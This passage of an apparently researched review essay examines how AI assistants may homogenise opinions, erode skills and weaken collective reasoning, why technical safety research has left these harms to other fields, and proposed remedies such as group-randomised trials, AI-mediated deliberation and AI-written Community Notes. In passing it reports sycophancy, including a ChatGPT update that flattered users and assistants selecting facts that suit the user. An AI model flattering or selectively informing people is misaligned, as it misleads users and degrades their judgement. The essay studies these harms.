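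These numbers are less striking when compared with a closer baseline. Responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated responses suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated responses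 are not a matched baseline.

Neither team has a good human comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the responses used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might choose it about as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

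Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request could make responses more varied. Asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses from 48 per cent to about 35. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A company could add such wording automatically, but the researchers did not establish whether it improved the responses.

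### From models to people and back

Similar answers could become a lasting problem if models learn from people who have learned from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loop might entrench a false belief in a whole population.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking imperfect measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, while the AI combines the estimates of all the users. The users do not realise that the AI's estimate already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means full weight. The group fails to reach the truth if:

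(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence is multiplied on each round trip between the AI and its users. The AI passes a fraction λ₂ of its confidence to each of the N − 1 users, and receives a fraction λ₁ back from each. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, one unit of confidence becomes 1.21 units after one round trip and 6.7 after ten. New measurements accumulate too slowly to offset this growth, so early evidence dominates permanently. With both weights at 0.09, the unit shrinks to 0.12 after ten trips, and the group eventually finds the right answer.

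A hundred users are therefore enough to keep the group from settling exactly on the truth, if each gives the AI just over a tenth of full weight and the AI gives each of them the same. The result does not show how far off the group will be. The average of 100 independent measurements typically has a tenth of the error of a single one, so a group that stopped learning early could still be nearly right, though it would be further off if the early measurements shared an error. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that fact-checking could weaken the loop.

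They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with opinions on four contested topics from Reddit. Another copy played an authority that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, which the others took into account. On all four topics, opinions ended near one extreme or the other. In the run on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two camps and had gathered near one extreme after 200 rounds. The researchers set the simulated agents' level of trust and gave them no new evidence.

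Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, especially those related to morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

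| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models learn from what people write and prefer | A known part of how developers train models |
| Models' answers change people's opinions | Observed in experiments |
| Those changed opinions shape the next model | Assumed in the mathematics and imitated in the simulation |
| Variety falls as the loop repeats | Simulated, with mixed signs in WildChat |
| A population settles permanently on a false belief | Derived mathematically, not observed |

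The concepts in a message are also not the same as the sender's beliefs. A new model version that was better at programming could change what people asked about without changing what they thought. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why variety dropped, and call their evidence preliminary.

### Calculators and search engines

One view is that AI is another tool like the calculator, which most people would not give up to stay good at long division. On this view, losing a skill does little harm if the tool is always available. AI may also help people gain new skills. *We Need Guidelines for Learning and AI* (Young, 2026) lists cheap and patient tutoring, explanations on demand and extra practice among AI's benefits, alongside the risk that students will have it do their homework.

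Liu and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier tools because it will attempt almost any problem, rarely refuses and answers at once. A person with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and a person with a search engine has traditionally had to choose between sources. They add that some skills are worth having even when a machine can supply the answers, because a student who does not understand fractions will struggle with algebra. They argue that AI is worse than earlier tools, but their trials did not test this because no group had a calculator. A device that displayed the answer to each fraction problem might have caused the same drop.

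Another proposed difference is that AI answers in fluent language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that people see a mind behind such language much as they see faces in clouds, even when they know they are using software. They may then treat the software like a trusted expert, which few people do with a calculator. This could explain why users stop checking its answers, but Freire and colleagues reviewed existing work and did not measure how much checking declines.

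The loop that Qiu and colleagues describe also distinguishes language models from calculators, which do not learn from their users. Recommendation systems on social media do, and studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether they create echo chambers. Those systems mostly tailor content to each person, whereas developers have mainly trained language models on the combined preferences of all users, which would tend to produce one large echo chamber instead of many small ones.

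Informed people can disagree about whether a town should keep its speed limit. If they all take their answer from similar assistants, fewer of them will be able to notice what it leaves out. Nobody objects when calculators give everyone the same answer, because a sum has only one correct result and anyone can check it by hand.

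## Why technical safety research left these harms to other fields

Management scholars, psychologists and education researchers produced much of the evidence on lost skills and homogenisation. Technical safety researchers produced less, although several of their recent research agendas mention such harms.

### What recent agendas include

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides severe harms from advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's training would not prevent them. The voting loss among the 101 citizens fits this definition well. However, the paper sets structural risks aside and plans research on misuse and misalignment.

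*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) has a broader scope and includes social questions among its 18 challenges, but collective epistemics is not one of them. The paper covers misinformation and manipulation under malicious use, and overreliance under untrustworthy systems.

Other programmes use the term "resilience", meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research on societal resilience alongside work on assessing, building and controlling AI systems. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced grants for "systemic AI safety" in 2024 and included deepfakes and misinformation among its examples of risks. Shahar Avin, one of the programme's first leaders, had helped write the 2020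 report on epistemic security.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco. It describes safety as at least as much a property of a system as of a model, but "system" here mainly means a product with its filters and other tools, not the public that uses it. The paper's five research priorities are wider participation, better content filters, safety infrastructure for the whole industry, safeguards for AI agents and fuller lists of harms. Damage to shared reasoning could be included in those lists, but it is not a priority of its own.

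Recent agendas mention these harms, usually under a broad heading about society, but none of the five makes them a main research problem.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorts the risks addressed in 383 AI safety papers into eight types, none of which concerns public knowledge. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential works. The most common type of risk was noise and outliers, for example when a classifier fails because somebody has mislabelled its training data. The others were lack of monitoring, system misspecification, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing data and undesirable behaviour.

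This absence is partly a result of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers. Their search would find a study of AI and misinformation only if it also used one of the three words, and they excluded papers that did not give the need for safe AI algorithms as a motive. They also ended the search on 1 November 2023, before most of the experiments on sycophancy and persuasion. Their review therefore covers work presented as safety research up to that date.

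The AI safety papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed often mentioned society. The largest cluster of terms that occurred together in the titles and abstracts concerned people, trust, accountability and the field's motives. Shelby and colleagues had noticed that machine learning papers also cite social harm as a reason for the work but rarely measure it.

### Four fields and one adviser

Other fields do study how AI affects what people believe. The table simplifies them, since many researchers work in more than one.

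| Field | Main subject | Usual methods | Typical venues | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation research | False content and the platforms that spread it | Tracing posts, checking facts, surveys | Journals of communication and political science | Private conversations, which leave no public post |
| AI ethics | Justice, power and whose values a system serves | Audits, participatory design, legal and social analysis | The FAccT and AIES conferences | Harm that falls on everybody about equally |
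| Human-computer interaction | How people use and rely on systems | Interviews, user studies, experiments | The CHI conference | What happens when many users' choices combine |
| Technical safety research | The behaviour and inner workings of models | Benchmarks, simulated attacks, interpretability | Machine learning conferences, company reports | What people do with acceptable answers |

Suppose researchers from four fields each examined the adviser that all 101 citizens follow. The misinformation researcher would find no campaign of falsehoods. The ethicist might find that the adviser served rich and poor citizens equally well. The human-computer interaction researcher could report that people trusted it about as much as its accuracy warranted, and the safety researcher could report that it was honest. All four could be right, but none would have compared the majority's accuracy with and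 without the adviser.

Specialists may not talk to each other even when their work overlaps. François and colleagues describe a gap between "trust and safety", the work of protecting people from harmful content and behaviour online, and "responsible AI". The two fields use different terms and lists of harms, and their organisations and training keep them apart, so lessons from one are slow to reach the other.

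Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and 609 contained both.

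The study's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same community. The figure was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics author. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two communities counts once in the total but lowers the within-community share of each. For every 100 such collaborations, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, would be within a single community.

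This calculation has to leave out authors who had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller based their network on the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 2,328 of them (51 per cent) had worked on both. The 83.1 per cent therefore seems to describe how specialists choose their co-authors, and to omit the people most likely to connect the two communities. Specialists do prefer to work within their own community, since about half of their collaborations would have stayed within it if they had chosen partners at random. But the field as a whole is less divided than the 83.1 per cent suggests.

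Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship routes from safety authors to ethics authors. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of this concentration comes from prolific authors who connect others regardless of subject. The length of the routes gives clearer evidence of separation. 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels.

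The study can show that two of the four fields are partly separate. But none of the twelve conferences specialises in human-computer interaction or communication research, so the study cannot show how separate either field is from the people who study reliance or misinformation.

### What researchers say about studying people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked researchers why work on AI safety and ethics so rarely involves human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers, of whom 32 were mainly technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying people and technology together), 25 in governance and 10 in ethics or philosophy. They also interviewed 17 of them. In every group they compared, people said they would value doing more human research than they did.

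Participants rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Obstacle | All researchers | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

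Lack of time was the greatest obstacle, at 2.6 overall. One interviewee could not run a $300,000 study, while another said a computational paper cost under $1,000. A third said field studies could take ten times as long and yield a smaller sample.

The survey found that technical researchers differed from researchers in other disciplines in their uncertainty about methods and their preference for existing data. It found no significant difference between disciplines in time and money as obstacles to studying people. This suggests that time and money limit such research in every discipline, and that training makes technical researchers less likely to attempt it.

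Bo and colleagues also asked how useful different methods would be against four risks. The sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people, such as testing a remedy with users, 0.74 points higher than methods that do not, such as building an automated benchmark. This preference was weaker by 0.38 points for less serious risks, 0.33 for future risks and 0.32 among technical researchers. If the 0.74 refers to a serious present risk and the effects are additive, technical researchers would prefer methods that involve people by 0.42 points for such a risk. For the erosion of skills, which participants considered present but less serious, technical researchers would be almost indifferent, preferring these methods by only 0.04 points.

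Most participants came through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, and those who agreed to an interview were probably particularly interested in human research. The wider field may be less interested. Participants also reported their own motives, and few researchers would readily say that they avoid a subject because it would hurt their careers, which may partly explain why career effects scored only 0.93.

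### Testing the proposed reasons

Safety researchers did take up some harms to collective epistemics, so the obstacles to human research cannot fully explain why they mostly left the others alone. Comparing the two groups of harms gives a rough test of the other proposed explanations.

| Harm | Visible in one answer or conversation? | Could one developer fix it? | Sudden catastrophe? | Must somebody decide what is true? | Taken up by safety research? |
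|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Yes | Largely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Sometimes | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Largely | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Lost skills | Rarely | Partly | No | No | Little |
| Homogenisation across assistants | No | No | No | No | Little |

Only the first column closely matches the last. There are only five cases, and several entries are debatable, but the comparison counts against some popular explanations.

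One explanation, that safety researchers care only about sudden catastrophe, can account for what a company's risk thresholds leave out better than for what researchers choose to study. It fits OpenAI's 2025 criteria for tracking a risk. But safety researchers also studied false statements and sycophancy, which are not sudden catastrophes, and the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly dealt with ordinary engineering faults.

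Another explanation, though only a partial one, is that researchers are reluctant to rule on what is true. That reluctance is reasonable, and Evans and colleagues shared it. The subject has since become more political. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation from the federal government's framework for managing AI risk. But truthfulness raises this problem more directly than anything else in the table, and it was among the first things safety researchers measured. They could also test whether people still practise a skill, or whether four assistants give the same answer, without settling any political dispute.

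The lack of an accountable developer explains the evidence better. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI withdrew it within days, but no company can restore variety to the opinions of people who use several companies' assistants. DeepMind's definition of structural risks covers such cases. However, this explanation is hard to separate from the problem of measurement, because a harm that appears in one model's answers usually has one developer who can correct it.

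Safety researchers often work by improving a score, so they have little to work on when a harm has no agreed metric. One interviewee told Bo and colleagues that people in the field had "this obsession with a single metric", even when the number was arbitrary. Another admitted that their own work assumed somebody else had already done the really hard part, defining a bad output. The lack of metrics is a partly circular explanation, since metrics come from people who work on a problem. Sycophancy, for example, had no standard measure until researchers wrote tests for it. A third interviewee suggested looking for a collection of indicators of human disempowerment instead of one benchmark.

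Some researchers do not study these harms because they believe other fields are dealing with them. The 2021 agenda covered only machine learning but described policy work as important, and Critch and Russell assigned the study of companies' effects on users mainly to social scientists. The experiments by psychologists and management scholars give this belief some basis. But a policy manager told Bo and colleagues that the studies needed for AI policy did not yet exist. The manager's organisation pays for student fellowships at universities, partly because universities, unlike many companies and charities, have ethics committees that can approve research on people.

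Lack of data mostly affects researchers outside AI companies, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can study their own usage records. Those companies also employ many technical safety researchers, so lack of data cannot explain why they have published so little on how their users' beliefs vary as a group.

The evidence suggests that technical safety research left these harms to other fields mainly because of its unit of analysis and the training that goes with it. It does not show whether better metrics or more money would have changed this. The reasons probably reinforce each other, since a harm that nobody measures produces little evidence, and without evidence it is easy to rate the harm as less serious.

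### Whether the boundary should move

A technical researcher could reply that the boundary is sensible. *Concrete Problems* was productive because it picked out a few questions that small teams could test, and a field that took on every social effect of AI might make slower progress on all of them. Somebody trained to find flaws in neural networks has no special knowledge of how communities form opinions. Safety researchers also need governments with different politics to trust them enough to act on warnings about dangerous models, and staying out of disputes about public debate helps keep that trust.

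The point about expertise has support from people who want more human research. Interviewees complained to Bo and colleagues about experiments with weak controls and studies whose methods could not answer their research questions. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a result look valid. A poor study of how AI affects voters could do more harm than no study if a company used it as proof that its assistant was safe.

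Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a broader definition of AI safety. Under their Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but do not follow it in practice. In philosophical terms, it is these researchers' "manifest" concept, the one they believe they use, but not their "operative" concept, the one that guides their work. Misinformation and distortions of the democratic process clearly count as safety problems under the manifest concept, yet safety researchers often treat them as marginal or as another field's subject.

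Harding and Kirk-Giannini attribute technical safety research's neglect of these harms partly to a habit of defining safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, and partly to a newer view of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They argue for a wide definition using conceptual engineering, which asks which concept it would be best to have, rather than how people already use the term. The definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, which projects get funding and which experts governments consult.

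Proponents of the Safety Conception want people to judge each project on its merits, whichever kind of harm it addresses. Some harms may still deserve more attention than others. Someone who accepts the conception could work only on rogue AI because that danger seemed greatest, but could not dismiss a study of AI and public opinion on the ground that it was not safety research.

The definition of AI safety also covers non-technical work, such as a political scientist testing a new format for public consultations so that AI-written letters cannot overwhelm officials. One can therefore agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about the field as a whole and still want machine learning researchers to keep to machine learning. Their second conclusion, that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should work together more closely, is harder to reconcile with keeping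 the current boundary.

Explainable AI, a neighbouring field, shows a risk of developing technical methods without studying how people respond to them. Its researchers assumed, without adequate testing, that people would make better decisions if a system gave reasons for its output. According to Bo and colleagues, later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and decide worse. Safety measures such as stating confidence levels could have the same problem, because they help only if users respond to them sensibly.

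### The position paper of 2026

*AI Epistemic Risks* is an attempt to work across these boundaries. Yang wrote it with 29 colleagues, including Hackenburg, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran experiments on persuasion, and Seger, who worked on epistemic security. The group also includes Casper and Bengio, who are known for work on AI safety, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who reviewed the AI safety literature.

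Yang and colleagues group the harms by mechanism. Persuasion and manipulation include deliberate uses, such as radicalising people or escalating a conflict, and unintended ones, such as sycophancy. They think cognitive offloading could lead to mental decline, because people can hand over thinking to AI in a qualitatively different way than they could to earlier technologies. Feedback loops can run between people and AI or between AI systems, and Yang and colleagues say these loops already cause homogenisation and might also lead to fragmentation. Unlike sorting by accountability, grouping by mechanism lets researchers study how a harm works without first deciding who is to blame.

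The most ambitious claim is that the mechanisms probably amplify one another. The case of Ruth, the baker, shows how this might happen. If her assistant is usually right, she may stop checking its figures. She is then less likely to notice when it picks facts that suit her. She repeats its conclusion online, a later model is trained on what she and others have written, and her neighbours hear the same conclusion from their own assistants.

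Amplification can be limited or unlimited. Suppose the rate at which people check claims falls by 10 points, which leads, through the other mechanisms, to a further fall of 4 points, then another 1.6, and so on (the numbers are invented). The total fall approaches 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If each fall caused another at least as large, nothing in the process itself would stop it. These two cases call for very different policies, so the strength of each link matters.

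Researchers have mostly measured the links one at a time. People do worse on their own shortly after using AI, and conversations with AI change opinions, but these results do not show how much more persuadable people become once they have stopped checking. Some links may be weak. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded when participants were asked again, typically after ten months, and some kinds of AI help improved people's skills. Liu and colleagues present their short trials as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but note that little empirical work has examined how gradual risks develop. A lower score on three fraction problems is consistent with that hypothesis but does not show that a society would lose control of its institutions.

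*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* identifies a similar set of dangers: distortion and manipulation, collective loss of mental ability, and homogenisation. In its example of a loop without people, one AI system reports news and other systems absorb and spread it. Agreement between the two papers suggests that a common vocabulary is forming. The agreement is weak evidence of how serious the dangers are, since both papers draw on much of the same research.

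Yang and colleagues outline remedies that cover the design of AI systems, the way people interact with them, institutional reform and wider incentives. A laboratory can act on the first two, but legislatures, schools and news organisations would have to do much of the rest. Yang and colleagues also argue that a society that reasons badly will find it harder to deal with pandemics, wars or dangerous AI, which gives people who work on those dangers a reason to care. They therefore consider it urgent to act while institutions still can.

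*AI for epistemics*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gives more attention to the benefits. It also predicts feedback loops, but says they could easily make people's understanding much better. The tools discussed there would trace where a claim came from, show which other claims depend on the same evidence and gather the best arguments on each side. They could have helped Ruth find the missing injury figures. But the same discussion raises the possibility that most of the task is motivating people to seek accuracy at all. If so, better tools will mainly help those who already want to know whether they are wrong. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three assistants, about half preferred the one that agreed with them.

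## Research that would fill the gap

Most trials of how AI affects beliefs and skills have randomised individuals. That works for a conversation between strangers, but it can miss effects that pass from one person to another. If an employer gives an assistant to half the people in an office, the other half will hear its arguments from their colleagues. Both halves may then change together, and comparing them would show no effect.

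### Randomising whole groups

A group-randomised trial assigns whole offices, clubs or villages to have an AI assistant or go without one. Researchers can then test whether a group's majority vote becomes more accurate, and whether the group corrects a mistake after one member receives good evidence against it.

Such a trial needs more people, because members of a group resemble each other and each extra member adds less information. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

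1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of people in the same group.

In an invented example, researchers want to know whether using an AI assistant for a year changes how well people judge claims in the local news on their own. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5 per cent significance level, a trial that randomised individuals would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people with the assistant and 392 without.

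| Group size (m) | Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Groups in total | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | None | 1 | None | 784 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 70 | 1,750 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 5.8 | 182 | 4,550 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 48 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 20.8 | 164 | 16,400 |

Adding people to each group is a poor substitute for adding more groups. When ρ is 0.05, increasing group size from 25 to 100 reduces the number of groups needed by 22 but requires 3,050 more people in total.

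Gousopoulos's study of climate lessons, for example, assigned whole classes. Assuming classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.2, its 270 pupils provided about as much information as 47 pupils assigned individually.

The assistant may also raise ρ, the correlation within groups, if people who consult the same system give more similar answers. Researchers would then need a larger sample, but the rise would be evidence of homogenisation.

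Collective accuracy is even harder to measure because each group has only one majority vote. If the standard deviation of that accuracy between groups is 10 percentage points, a study of 70 groups could reliably detect a gap of about 7 points, while detecting a gap of 5 points would take 126.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody can keep an office free of AI for a year. If 80 per cent of people in the AI groups used an assistant and 40 per cent in the other groups did so anyway, the average difference would shrink to 0.4 of its full size, and the trial would need about six times as many groups. It would be easier to give everyone AI and compare two designs, such as one assistant shared by the whole group and a different assistant for each member.

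*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* adds that the loss of skills may take years to show, by which time the technology will have changed. Comparing designs also helps with this problem, because a company can keep a design when it replaces the underlying model. The trial would be equally useful whether it found a five-point loss in collective accuracy or ruled one out.

### Simulated institutions

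*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* proposes simulating public consultations, regulators and deliberative forums, with language models playing the participants, because a trial cannot test an institution that does not exist yet. Researchers could raise the number of AI-written comments until officials can no longer pick out the important comments. They could also measure how much the range of opinions narrows when most simulated citizens use the same model.

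The draft cites studies in which language models reproduced human behaviour in social experiments, and one that simulated a legislature. It also notes that simulations inherit the biases of their models, so researchers would have to calibrate them against real data.

A small example shows how much depends on that calibration. Suppose 300 residents of a town care strongly about a proposal and 9,700 care a little. When writing a letter takes an evening, 60 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second write one, so 65 per cent of the letters come from people who care strongly. If an assistant raises those rates to 80 and 10 per cent, that share falls to 20 per cent. This result depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent figure, which is a guess about how people behave when writing becomes easy, and a language model's guess may be no better.

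Simulated people are least reliable for studying homogenisation, because copies of one model, such as the 100 that Qiu and colleagues used, share habits that 100 real people would not. To test a simulation fairly, researchers could have it predict the result of a human trial before that result is published, since the model's training data may include the results of older trials. A simulation that repeatedly passed this test could help researchers choose which expensive trials to run.

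### Assistants that improve people's own judgement

Developers could train assistants on how well users later judge for themselves, as well as on their immediate reactions to replies. A company could randomly give users one of two versions for a month, then test the users without AI and reward the behaviour of the version whose users did better. Existing trials suggest this could help, since an AI tutor that guided pupils did less harm than one that gave answers. It would be harder than training on a thumbs-up, which arrives in seconds and concerns one reply. A test a month later gives one score for hundreds of replies, so developers could not tell from it which replies helped.

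A related target is calibrated trust, which means that people rely on an assistant when it is right and check it when it is wrong. The case of the 101 citizens shows how demanding this is. Suppose their adviser is wrong, a share a of them copy it, and the rest judge for themselves with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will probably be right only if

(1 − a) × 0.6 > 0.5

so fewer than 17 per cent of citizens can copy the mistake. If practice raised their unaided accuracy to 75 per cent, the group could tolerate copying by up to a third. An assistant that kept its users' skills sharp would therefore also make misplaced trust less dangerous.

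*Architecting Trust* proposes three standards for AI agents that gather and spread knowledge:

- **Competence.** An agent should pass expert-supervised tests in each field before wide use. It should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why a debate exists. It should also check the reliability of other agents that supply its information.
- **Falsifiability.** An agent should provide a record of its evidence and methods, and state what would make its conclusion wrong.
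- **Virtuous conduct.** An agent should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and look for evidence against its own view. Training should penalise it for reaching a goal by misleading a person or another agent.

The second standard would have helped Ruth, the baker who received five true but misleading facts about road injuries. An assistant that had to say what would overturn its conclusion might have told her that a town-wide fall in injuries would mean the roads were safer, and she would then have known which figure to look up.

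The proposal also calls for agents to support people's reasoning instead of replacing it. For example, an agent with access to a user's notes might ask what the user thinks of the structure before offering to write the essay. *Architecting Trust* acknowledges that users may find this behaviour unhelpful or pedantic. The standards are still a framework with no trial results. A useful first trial would plant errors in an agent's conclusions and measure whether people with access to its record of evidence find more of the errors than people without access.

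### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Even people with good judgement have to settle disagreements together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group, usually five people, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The machine uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the leading drafts. Members rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a new set.

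The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, a human mediator competed against the machine for a bonus, and members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

Tessler and colleagues also measured group agreement, the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question. It rose by about 8 points on average after mediation. In a group of five, one person changing sides can move the gap by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five groups. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

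The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

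However, the mediator does not check facts, so if every resident of Ruth's town had received the same five facts, it could have helped them agree on a false conclusion. The researchers also measured opinions right after the discussions, and the effects of persuasive AI conversations mostly fade within a year. A stronger test would use questions with known answers and divide the evidence among the group's members. The mediator would succeed if its groups were right more often than both a simple vote and an ordinary discussion, and still held the right answer months later.

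*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private exchanges with a machine may lack the body language and personal ties of a meeting. They also found that opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

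The strongest argument for AI is scale. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, whereas software can summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person. They warn that such summaries often underrepresent minority views, and they want AI kept at a distance from formal decisions.

Taiwan tried something similar in 2024. *AI Poses Risks* reports that the country convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures, and that an AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed with support from several parties. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed.

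### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, places short corrections under misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate them, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the rating model behind this rule, which predicts rater u's rating of note n as:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

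μ is the average rating, and i_u is the rater's generosity. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program infers from past ratings. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, so it accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The note's score, i_n, is the part of the rating that remains.

Suppose 90 supporters and 10 opponents of a speed limit rate two notes as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0). Supporters are at +1 on the scale and opponents at −1, all raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.5.

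| | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Overall average | Viewpoint (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bridging note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

The bridging note ranks above the partisan note despite its lower average rating. The real model also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Meta's Community Notes also requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past.

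The rule rewards agreement across viewpoints, so it would approve a false note that both sides believed and reject a true one that half the raters disliked. In practice the notes seem fairly reliable. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that judged 97 per cent of a set of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note were less likely to share the post.

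Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes while only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested. A program must first pass quality checks on 50 notes. After that, a net success rate of 10 per cent allows it to propose up to 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows up to 500.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that an AI program built by X's staff proposed 41 per cent of all notes in June 2026 and wrote 52 per cent of those rated helpful, while using 22 per cent of the ratings. The program saves raters' time partly by deleting notes that get poor early ratings. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI programs joined Community Notes.

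In an outside test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes were less likely to reach helpful status (13 per cent against 18), but they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

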